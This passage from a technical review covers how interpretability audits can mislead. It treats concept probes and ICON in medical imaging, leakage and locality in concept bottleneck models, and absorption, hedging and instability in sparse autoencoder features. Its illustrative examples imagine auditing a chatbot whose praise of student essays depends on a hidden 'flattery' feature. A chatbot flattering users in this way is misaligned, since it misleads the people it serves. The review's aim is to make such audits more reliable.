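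Increasing the pigmentation setting raised the logit of all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020, by 3.12 on average, and of all six trained on another collection, HAM10000, by 4.01 on average. Increasing the setting for regression, in which parts of a lesion turn pale or grey-blue, raised the logit of the first six ISIC classifiers by 2.17 on average, but had a clear effect on only one of the six HAM10000 classifiers. Rahman and colleagues call the regression result their weakest finding.

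Of 18 classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses, 11 responded more to pigmentation than to the other settings, so an auditor could easily have mistaken pigmentation's high rank for a sign of medical knowledge. The size of the response was more informative. The first six ISIC classifiers responded about four times as strongly as those trained on shuffled diagnoses, relative to the normal spread of each classifier's logits.

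It is still not certain that the classifiers relied on pigmentation. The pigmentation setting changed the blue-whitish veil by 7.2 standard deviations and pigmentation itself by only 3.2, as measured by a separate model that recognises the checklist features. A follow-up analysis attributed only 3–18% of the effect to the veil, but it left most of the variation in the logits unexplained.

Other methods produced different results for the same classifiers. TCAV's concept rankings had an average correlation of only 0.32 between classifiers trained with different random seeds. A regression of the logit on feature scores from real images was far more stable, with a correlation of 0.98. Blood vessels had the largest coefficient in all six of the first ISIC classifiers, yet increasing the blood vessel setting raised their logits by only 0.29 on average. Rahman and colleagues found that increasing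 this setting also reduced other features, which probably hid part of the response.

### Sex in a binge-drinking model

Rane and colleagues applied ICON, which divides a layer's variance among concepts, to two brain-scan models. The first was a network that distinguishes middle-aged and older people who binge drink at least weekly from people who never do. Its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing, so it might have found a weak sign of heavy drinking in the brain.

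ICON attributed about 40% of the variance in the network's output to sex and almost none to binge drinking after accounting for sex. The linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it assigned importance to binge drinking itself, body mass index and a history of addiction too. An auditor could not have told from the probe whether the network had learned anything besides sex.

To check whether the network used sex as a shortcut for predicting binge drinking, Rane and colleagues retrained it on a sample in which the two were uncorrelated. Accuracy fell to 53.3%. A second architecture trained on the original sample also had a large share for sex, about 46%, so the shortcut probably came from the data.

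The correlation between sex and binge drinking in the original sample was 0.23. If the sexes and the drinking groups are each split about evenly, predicting binge drinking from sex alone is correct (1 + 0.23)/2 = 61.5% of the time. The network was no more accurate than that.

The remaining 3.3 points above chance may include a small real signal, since they are a little over two standard errors for a test on about 1,200 people. Retraining gives indirect evidence about the original network, because it produces a different one. Balancing the sexes also weakens the link between binge drinking and anything else that differs between men and women, such as brain size. A more direct check would be to measure how well the original network separates binge drinkers from other people among men alone and among women alone.

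### Employment status in a brain-age model

The second network predicts people's ages from brain scans, with an average error of 2.89 years. Researchers hope that the *brain-age gap*, the difference between predicted and actual age, can reveal accelerated ageing. Rane and colleagues wanted to know whether scanner settings or social factors influenced the predictions.

The probe ranked employment status second, after age. This ranking could arise even if the network doesn't detect employment. Retired people tend to be older, so a probe can use the predicted age to identify who is likely to be retired. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in the predictions to age and less than 1% to all the other listed concepts combined.

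Rane and colleagues took the five concepts that each method ranked highest after age, which gave eight in total, and applied two independent checks.

- **Out-of-distribution test:** They selected one group of people in which the concept was no longer correlated with age and another in which it still was, with the same age distribution in both. If the network used the concept as a substitute for age, its error should be larger in the first group.
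- **Conditional independence test:** They predicted both the network's output and the concept from age and the other seven concepts, then tested whether the two sets of errors were correlated. A correlation would mean that the output still depended on the concept after accounting for the other variables.

| Concept | Probe rank | ICON rank | Change in error (years) | Conditional test, largest p-value in five runs |
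|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment status | 1 | – | Not possible | 0.15 |
| Sex | 2 | – | −0.002 | 0.44 |
| Reaction time | 3 | 2 | +0.010 | below 0.001 |
| Household income | 4 | – | +0.024 | 0.011 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 5 | 5 | +0.038 | 0.0065 |
| Scan date | – | 1 | Not possible | below 0.001 |
| Frequency of alcohol use | – | 3 | −0.031 | below 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | – | 4 | −0.069 | 0.48 |

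The conditional test did not support the probe's result for employment. The other check could not be run because it required a group in which employment and age were unrelated, and some age groups contained no retired people. This problem is common with concepts that are closely tied to the outcome, which are also the concepts most likely to mislead a probe.

None of the changes in error was significant, and the largest corresponds to about 25 days. However, the test could easily have missed modest effects. The rules allowed groups of as few as 200 people, and at that size a difference in average error would have to be roughly half a year for the test to detect it.

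The conditional test was significant for exactly the three concepts that ICON ranked highest. If the three significant concepts were drawn at random from the eight, this would happen 1 time in 56. But blood pressure, which both methods ranked fifth, narrowly missed the significance threshold of 0.00625. A significant result also doesn't necessarily indicate a shortcut. Alcohol can affect the brain, so a brain-age model's dependence on alcohol use may be legitimate.

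ICON left about 22% of the variance in the predictions unexplained. This is roughly the part that doesn't follow actual age, which researchers use as the brain-age gap. The listed concepts explained at most about 4% of the variation that age did not explain. This suggests that the listed scanner settings and social factors contribute little to the gap, at least for linear effects, but it does not show what causes the gap.

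### From single cases to failure rates

The studies differed most in what they could do with a doubtful result. Nicolson and colleagues compared vectors with one another, which gave them reasons to distrust the medical scores but could not show whether the model used rulers. Rane and colleagues could retrain a network without the suspected correlation. Rahman and colleagues became less confident in the regression finding when it failed on a second dataset.

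One case is enough to prove that a failure is possible, and the melanoma study showed that poor vectors can produce scores a dermatologist would find convincing. The binge-drinking study showed that a finding can pass a test it could have failed. But neither study shows how often TCAV misleads auditors or how often ICON succeeds. If a method were right in two randomly chosen cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 78% at the usual 95% confidence level. It would take 29 successes in a row to lower that limit to 10%.

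These cases were also not chosen at random. Nicolson and colleagues picked an example to illustrate problems with CAVs, and Rane and colleagues were demonstrating their own method. Nicolson and colleagues also reviewed papers that use CAVs in medical imaging and computer vision, and found almost none that checked for entanglement, spatial dependence or layer inconsistency. The few exceptions had only tested more than one layer. The reviewed papers' conclusions may still be right, but readers have little basis for judging them.

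A study of failure rates would also have to check the concepts that an audit does not flag. In the brain-age study, Rane and colleagues independently checked only concepts that at least one method had ranked in its top five. They did not check the other 22, so they would not have noticed a shortcut that both methods missed.

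## Tests of models built to predict through concepts

The models in the medical case studies predicted answers directly from images, so the auditors had to search the activations for concepts afterwards. Concept bottleneck models first predict named concepts and then compute the answer from them, which might seem to make this search unnecessary.

### The case for building concepts in

Koh and colleagues argue that when a model predicts through concepts, the explanation is part of the computation. A person can correct a concept score directly in such a bottleneck model. With an ordinary network, an auditor may find a direction that predicts a concept well but still not know how to change that concept alone.

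They simulated such corrections with their knee X-ray model, which uses ten clinical concepts to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. Replacing two predicted concepts with radiologists' values cut the typical (root-mean-square) error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Even without corrections, the bottleneck models were about as accurate as an ordinary network. On bird photographs, the bottleneck models misidentified 20–24% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. But when the researchers pasted the birds onto backgrounds that no longer matched those in training, the bottleneck models got about 49% wrong and the ordinary network 63%.

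There are three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independent:** the second part learns to compute the answer from the true concept labels.
- **Sequential:** the first part is finished before the second part learns from its predicted scores.
- **Joint:** both parts train together to minimise $L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda L_{\text{concepts}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of concept errors relative to errors in the answer.

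### How a concept score can carry something else

Suppose a hospital that treats severe arthritis puts a tag on its X-rays, and bone spurs happen to be equally common in severe and mild cases. A jointly trained model might produce these scores:

| X-ray | Score for "bone spur" | Concept reported | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spur, tag | 0.7 | Spur | Severe |
| Spur, no tag | 0.6 | Spur | Mild |
| No spur, tag | 0.4 | No spur | Severe |
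| No spur, no tag | 0.3 | No spur | Mild |

With a threshold of 0.5, every concept prediction is correct, but the second part can learn that 0.7 and 0.4 mean "severe". The grade then depends entirely on the tag, which is not on the list of concepts. Researchers call this *leakage*. Leakage also undermines corrections. If a radiologist confirms a spur by setting the score to 1, the information about the tag disappears, and the second part receives a value that never occurred in training.

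*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates leakage with a model that predicts "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Concept accuracy can't rule out this kind of leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes a *sufficient* representation, which keeps all the information about a concept, from a *minimal* one, which contains nothing else. High concept accuracy is evidence only that a representation is sufficient.

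### The early experiments

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained knee models with only one of the ten concepts in the bottleneck. A model that used only that concept should do no better than one given its true value. The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44–0.50 grades, compared with 0.59–0.80 for models given the true value. This was almost as accurate as a joint model with all ten concepts, which had an error of 0.42, so an auditor could have wrongly concluded that a single clinical sign nearly determines the grade. Independently trained models had errors of 0.58–0.79, about the same as models given the true value.

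Leakage can occur even without joint training, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They took a set of handwritten digits without any fours or fives and trained a network to score each image for "is a 4" and "is a 5". A second network then used only these two scores to tell odd digits from even ones. The true labels were "no" for every image, so the second network's accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The scores vary with an image's distance from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", which gives some information about the digit's shape.

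One remedy is to round the scores to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that this brought accuracy back down to about 50% on datasets whose concepts were unrelated to the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues were less optimistic, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can describe an image in some detail. Ten such answers can distinguish up to 1,024 groups of images. Independent training is a stronger safeguard, because the second part never trains on predicted concepts and so can't learn to use patterns in their errors.

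### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true label does. For concept $i$, their concepts-task leakage score is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Here $c_i$ is the true concept, $\hat{c}_i$ is the predicted score and $y$ is the answer. $H(y)$ measures the uncertainty about the answer, and the mutual information $I$ measures how much of that uncertainty is removed by knowing the concept or the score. In the spur example, the true concept removes none of it and the predicted score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. A second measure makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts.

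The researchers compared two models trained on images of 3D shapes. Both had concept and task accuracy of 100.0%. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model was as accurate as a task predictor trained on the true concepts. The other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower. Both leakage scores correctly identified the worse model.

Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was lowest on the skin lesion dataset, where CTL accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between models. An older measure had a correlation of −0.06 on the same dataset. Increasing $\lambda$ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and values above about 10 sometimes harmed task performance or increased leakage again. Leakage estimates may also depend on the tools used. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based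 Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of classifier affected the stability of their measure.

A low leakage score is not enough to make an explanation trustworthy. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score, CTL, for four designs, each trained once. CTL was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers, and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. The fourth design, ECBM, had the lowest score, 0.002, because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

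Other models deliberately include a path that bypasses the concepts. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), making such models rely on the concepts alone can greatly reduce their accuracy. Developers with an incomplete list of concepts therefore face a dilemma, but the bypass leaves part of the model unexplained to the auditor.

### Concepts predicted from the wrong part of the image

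Even without leakage, a "tail colour" score might depend on parts of the image other than the tail. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested whether concept scores depend only on the relevant region of the image. They began with simple pictures in which each position contained a triangle or a square, chosen independently. After training, they left the pixels at one position unchanged and searched for the changes elsewhere that would most alter that position's concept score.

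The scores, which range from 0 to 1, moved by at least 0.4 on average in every convolutional network tested, and by over 0.9 in the seven-layer ones. All these networks had perfect concept accuracy, and correlation can't explain the result because the shapes were independent. But the test searches for the worst case, and it can produce images unlike any the model would receive in use.

In a milder test, the researchers masked either the concept's own region or an unrelated concept's region and measured the average change in the concept score.

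| Images | Model | Own region masked | Unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Simple shapes | Concept embedding | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Birds | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Everyday scenes | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes | Concept embedding | 0.024 | 0.020 |

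On simple shapes, the ordinary model responded mainly to the right region, despite its poor result in the worst-case search. On birds, which part the researchers covered made almost no difference. Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models partly because they did better in the worst-case search (0.72 compared with 1.00). The masking results don't support that recommendation, since these models responded about equally to both regions on all three datasets.

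The bird labels probably encourage this behaviour. Koh and colleagues gave all training photographs of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. A network can therefore predict "white tail" by recognising the species, even in a photograph where the tail is hidden.

This problem lies in the model's own concept predictor, so the developer has to retrain it, whereas an auditor could fix the spatially dependent CAVs found in the Elements experiments by using better probe images. Raman and colleagues found that training with more varied combinations of concepts made each concept's score less sensitive to other concepts. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) presents a design whose heatmaps usually highlight the right part of the object, but heatmaps are weaker evidence than masking.

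### Correlated concepts

If two concepts usually appear together, a model can learn one and use it to predict the other. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) studied this with generated images of solids such as rings, cubes and many-faced balls. When rings and balls always appeared together in training, the model recognised rings with 99.5% accuracy but balls with only 43% on test images without the correlation.

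With 10,000 training images, accuracy for the balls began to fall only at correlations of about 0.9. With fewer images, it fell at weaker correlations. When cubes and cones always appeared together, accuracy for cylinders also fell, to 81%, perhaps because cubes and cylinders share visual features that the network no longer learned. Training a separate network for each concept raised accuracy for cylinders to 99%.

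Ordinary test accuracy can hide the problem, so Heidemann and colleagues suggest comparing accuracy on images that contain both concepts or neither with accuracy on images that contain exactly one. In a model for German traffic signs, this comparison suggested that the model had learned the digit 1 well and the digit 2 poorly. But erasing the 1 barely affected either score, while erasing the 2 changed both, so an auditor who used only the first check would have suspected the wrong concept.

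At a correlation of 0.94, giving more weight to training images with exactly one of the two concepts raised accuracy from 72% to 81% for balls and from 76% to 83% for cubes. If each concept appears in half the images, only 3% of images at this correlation contain exactly one concept. At a correlation of 1, no images do, so weighting can't help.

### ConceptSMILE

Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (July 2026) published *ConceptSMILE*, a method for auditing any system that produces concept scores. They tested it on two systems that describe photographs of the retina: MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about such images. The concepts were lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

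The method divides each photograph into about seven regions and blacks out different combinations of them. For each of 40 photographs, the researchers made 50 such versions and recorded how much each concept score changed. They then trained a small model to predict these changes from the list of masked regions, giving more weight to versions that resembled the original. This small model estimates which regions matter for each concept. The audit has five measures:

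- **Attribution accuracy:** whether the important regions contain the concept.
- **Fidelity:** how well the small model predicts the changes in the concept score.
- **Faithfulness:** the correlation between how much of the concept's evidence the masks remove and how much its score changes.
- **Stability:** how far the important regions stay the same after the researchers add a date or a hospital logo.
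- **Consistency:** how little the results vary when they repeat the analysis.

No system or concept was best on every measure. Average fidelity, where 1 is perfect, was 0.85 for MedSAM and 0.51 for the vision-language model. The vision-language model's faithfulness results were clearest for blood vessels, with correlations of 0.58–0.71 on all four image collections. Adding a logo barely changed MedSAM's important regions for the optic disc on three collections (overlap of 0.91–0.99), but the overlap was only 0.45 on the fourth.

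Some of these measures are hard to interpret. Blood vessels cover much of the retina, so blacking out more of the image nearly always removes more vessels. A model that became less confident as the picture got darker could therefore score well on faithfulness for vessels. The measures also conflict for lesions in MedSAM. Its faithfulness correlations were highest for lesions on three of the four collections, but the AUC for attribution was below 0.5 on all four, which means that regions with lesions tended to receive less importance than regions without them.

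Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove causation. The audit covers only the step from image to concept. Neither system made a diagnosis from the concepts, so the study could not show whether a diagnosis depended on them or whether their scores leaked information. The researchers also had to leave out Gemini, a commercial model, because the repeated queries seemed to trigger the provider's restrictions.

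### What remains for the auditor

Building concepts into a model solves part of the auditor's problem if the developer trains the model's two parts independently and lets no information bypass the concepts. The auditor can then find out exactly how the second part uses each concept score by changing the score and recomputing the answer. In a jointly trained model, the same test can mislead because the score may contain information other than the concept (leakage). A large drop in accuracy after replacing all the concepts with their true values reveals leakage, but according to Parisini and colleagues, good accuracy after the replacement does not rule it out.

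The remaining problem is in the concept predictor. In the X-ray example, independent training would stop the second part from learning to detect the tag through small differences in the spur score. But if tagged X-rays in the training data usually showed spurs, the concept predictor could still use the tag to predict a spur. The explanation would be correct that the grade depends on the spur score, but the auditor would still have to find out what that score depends on. With 112 bird concepts, the auditor would have to check 112 outputs instead of one explanation of the final answer.

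These checks are easier than searching an ordinary network for unknown concepts, because each output has a name and a set of labelled examples. An auditor who suspects the hospital tag can test its effect on the spur score directly, but a tag that nobody suspects could still go unnoticed.

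## Tests of features learned by sparse autoencoders

Probes, CAVs and bottleneck models all start from a list of concepts, so they can miss a hospital tag that nobody suspects the model of using. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to avoid this problem, because an auditor can search the features an SAE has learned for anything the model shouldn't be using.

### How an SAE builds and labels its dictionary

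An SAE's encoder computes the coefficients $c$ from the activations $a$, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

$$c = \sigma(Wa + b), \qquad \hat{a} = Dc + d.$$

Each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature, and $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. A feature is *active* on an input if its coefficient is positive. Training adjusts $W$, $D$, $b$ and $d$ to minimise the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the coefficients. Many newer designs replace the penalty with other limits. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients for each input, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

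This objective rewards short, accurate sums. Researchers hope that the shortest sums use the same concepts as the model, but the objective doesn't require this.

A language model usually writes a feature's label from the passages on which the feature is most active. The interpretability score is how accurately the label predicts the feature's activity on new passages. Such a label describes when a feature is active, not how it affects the output, so an auditor who wants to know the effect needs other evidence. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) read a feature's effect from the model's weights by listing the words whose scores its direction raises most. By their criteria, only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma models raised the scores of a coherent group of words. Removing these features changed the score of their top word by a median of 0.8 to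 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of similar strength.

### When a general feature goes silent

A larger dictionary often divides a concept among several narrower features, which researchers call *splitting*. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one feature for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for those beginning with a capital "L". Splitting does little harm if the auditor finds all the narrower features.

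*Absorption* is harder to notice. Suppose a language model stores "starts with S" along (1, 0) and "the word *short*" along (0, 1), so that the activations for "short" are (1, 1). An SAE with two features could represent them in either of these ways:

| Feature directions | Coefficients for "short" | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

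A sparse autoencoder can represent the word "short" with two active features, one for words that start with S and one for "short" itself, or with only the "short" feature, if that feature has absorbed the "starts with S" direction. Both options reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The general feature is then inactive on "short" but still active on "sun", "sugar" and every other word that begins with S, so anyone who looked at its examples would label it "starts with S".

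In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that otherwise tracked words beginning with S but did not activate on "short". A feature for the word "short" activated instead, and removing it affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than removing any other feature. When the researchers first took out the part of the "short" feature that pointed towards "starts with S", removing the rest of it no longer had a significant effect. The model was still using the first letter, but the SAE represented that information in a feature with a different label.

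Absorption can produce a false negative in an audit. Suppose an auditor finds a "flattery" feature in a chatbot and switches it off to test whether the chatbot's praise of student essays depends on flattery. If a feature for "praise of student essays" has absorbed flattery, the "flattery" feature is already at zero on these texts. Switching it off changes nothing, and the auditor wrongly reports that the praise doesn't depend on flattery.

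Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only when the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature clearly takes its place.

### Correlated features and changes of wording

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but causes *hedging*, in which correlated features merge. Suppose a ruler adds 1 to one activation and a plaster adds 1 to another. Rulers appear in 40% of the photographs, and plasters appear in a quarter of those and nowhere else. An SAE with one feature and no constant term reconstructs the activations best using the direction (1, 0.3), rather than the ruler's own direction, (1, 0). The tilted ruler vector has the same kind of entanglement, but here the training objective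 causes it, not the auditor's choice of examples.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, measured hedging in language models by adding 64 features to a trained SAE and continuing the training. If an old feature had contained part of a new one, it should shift along the new feature's direction as that part moved out. The shifts were largest in small dictionaries, but even with 65,536 features they were larger than expected by chance. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, reduce absorption, but their small inner dictionaries show more hedging. Changing dictionary size therefore reduces one problem but worsens the other.

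Features can also stop activating when a text is reworded. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. For rare features in TopK SAEs, raising the limit $k$ from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but lowered this rate from 65% to 50%. Many rare features barely rank in the top $k$, so a small change can push them out. An extra training objective that keeps such features ranked above competing ones raised the rate by about nine percentage points. Some rare features may be meant to track wording, and those should stop activating on a paraphrase. But an auditor who checks for a rare behaviour with one phrasing could easily miss it.

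### A test with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the usual scores would reveal an SAE that had failed to learn the right features. They first generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, to match the data.

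When all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none. These three designs still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations.

In a more realistic version, the most common features were active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about 3 in a million. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common.

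The long tail of feature frequencies explains much of this gap. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, while the median feature is active in only about one in 2,200 samples. An SAE can therefore score well on reconstruction and still miss most of the features. This is a particular problem for an auditor looking for a rare behaviour.

TopK also outperformed the other designs on *SynthSAEBench* (2026), an artificial benchmark with correlated features. With a limit of 20, the average similarity between a true feature and the nearest learned one was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31–0.44 for the others. Raising the limit to 100 increased TopK's average to 0.83. But in another synthetic experiment, which Lamsiyah and colleagues describe in their survey, raising TopK's limit from 20 to 50 cut recovery from 98% to 23%. The right limit for a real model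 is unknown, so a good synthetic result gives an auditor limited reassurance.

### Partly random SAEs

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions that could learn only in part:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.
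- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine when each feature is active stay random.

The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability and the trained ones scored 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The table shows other results for BatchTopK SAEs at one layer of Gemma-2-2B. *Probing* is the accuracy of predicting a concept, such as sentiment, from the best one or five features. *Editing* measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

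| | Trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The small gaps are a serious problem for these tests, but the baselines are only partly random. Interpretability depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and both versions with a frozen decoder have a fully trained encoder. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The soft-frozen directions must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points, but this still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 to a true feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. However, tightening the limit to 0.95, which reduces that maximum to 0.31, lowered the editing score only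 from 0.73 to 0.68.

At the other two layers tested, trained SAEs and baselines had similar editing scores mostly because neither could make the edits. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. Trained SAEs scored 0.51–0.53 and the baselines 0.48–0.52. One baseline scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance.

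Trained SAEs were also significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs in general. An auditor can't tell from good scores alone whether an SAE has learned the model's concepts or found a convenient way to combine nearly random directions.

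If these scores can't detect whether an SAE has recovered the true features, they also can't show that a TopK SAE has failed to recover them. The same caution therefore applies to the paper's suggestion that TopK's success on artificial data does not carry over to real models, which is based on partly random TopK SAEs also scoring nearly as well as trained ones on real models.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the baselines alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap between them on each measure. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds the opposite control, an artificial SAE built to contain the true features. A benchmark that measures feature recovery should rank this SAE well above a random one.

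### Training the SAE again

An auditor can also train a second SAE on the same model with a different random seed and check which features appear in both. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE for Llama 3 8B reappeared with a different seed.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports a better result for a smaller dictionary. Across 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, a feature had on average a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Features that reappeared almost every time accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Those that almost never reappeared often responded to word fragments or punctuation. As a group, the unstable features still covered much the same part of the activation space in each run,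 so different runs often captured the same information with different features.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the importance of each feature in a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder by how much removing it harmed the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

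In many language models, a few activations take enormous values at certain positions, so most of the variance in a layer lies along one direction. Each SAE reconstructed this direction from a different set of features, whose unwanted parts cancelled out. Removing one of these features upset the cancellation and damaged the model's predictions, which made the feature look important. An auditor who started with the features that seemed most important would mostly have been inspecting artifacts of training.

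This is compatible with the finding that stable features have most of the effect. That finding came from removing large random samples of stable and unstable features, while the misleading features that Delisle and Tan found make up only about 1% of a dictionary.

The dominant direction also inflates reconstruction scores. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it accounts for about 99.89% of the variance, so an SAE that reconstructs it perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variance still explains 99.96% of the total. Delisle and Tan therefore remove this direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that reappear rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, but the share across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%. Some of the remaining instability may come from short training, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)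 found that features became more reproducible with more data, even after most other scores had levelled off.

Reproducibility also depends on the SAE's design, and the design that best recovers known features may not be the most reproducible. TopK SAEs did best in the synthetic tests, but in Delisle and Tan's comparison their most important features were usually the least reproducible. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty reproduced at least 95% of their most important features. Even a feature that appears in every training run may be misleading, because absorption lowers the training loss whatever the seed.

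### One label for many features

A label can describe a feature accurately without distinguishing it from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) analysed 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features, and 82% of all features shared their label with at least one other. After reading a label, an auditor would still have to choose among about seven features on average.

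These figures probably overstate the ambiguity in a typical audit. They combine two models and many layers, so some repetition is natural, and most of the most common labels concern singular and plural forms, which suggests that the features came from a narrow area of grammar. But automatic labels may be written less carefully than these handwritten ones. McCann expects them to repeat more often but did not test this.

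Shared labels can lead to false negatives. If five features all deserve the label "flattery", switching off one may have little effect because the other four remain. The usual interpretability score doesn't detect this problem, because it measures how well a description predicts when a feature is active, and "flattery" could do so equally well for all five. McCann proposes testing the description on pairs of texts, one that activates only the feature in question and one that activates only a similar feature. A score near 0.5 would mean the label doesn't distinguish between the two features.

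Labels can also be too broad. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that 30–78% of the top candidates for "reasoning" features, depending on the model, layer and data, were active mainly on a small set of words. A feature that responds to "therefore" may be useful, but the model could still be reasoning when that feature is inactive.

### Position in a text

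Image CAVs can miss a concept that appears in a new location because a CAV for an image layer has separate entries for each position in the grid. An SAE for a language model applies the same encoder to each word's activations wherever the word appears, so its features can depend on the word's position only if the activations contain information about it.

Some features learned by sparse autoencoders track position in a text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) identified features that track the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence, and Delisle and Tan found 62 features in a Llama model that were active almost only at the first position. These features mostly represent position itself, but it matters more to an auditor whether a feature for something else, such as flattery, works equally well throughout a text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*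 (2025) found that features were somewhat more likely to fail to respond when the relevant word came early, though most still responded. Early words also have less context before them, so position may not be the cause.

Image models offer clearer evidence that SAEs can capture location. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) found about 20 features that together mapped the image grid. Setting them to zero reduced a probe's accuracy at identifying an image patch's exact position from 99.7% to 22.9%, while zeroing a random set of the same size barely affected it. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a test that could be adapted for text. The test takes two slightly shifted crops of an image and compares a feature's activity on the patches they share. An auditor could move a flattering sentence through a long document and check whether a flattery feature stays active. There is still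 too little evidence on text to tell whether position causes false negatives for SAEs as location does for CAVs.

### Comparisons with simple probes

When an auditor already has a concept in mind, a linear probe usually detects it better than an SAE feature does. None of the SAEs in the first-letter tests by Chanin and colleagues matched a probe. On *SynthSAEBench*, probes had an average F1 score of 0.97, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE design. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

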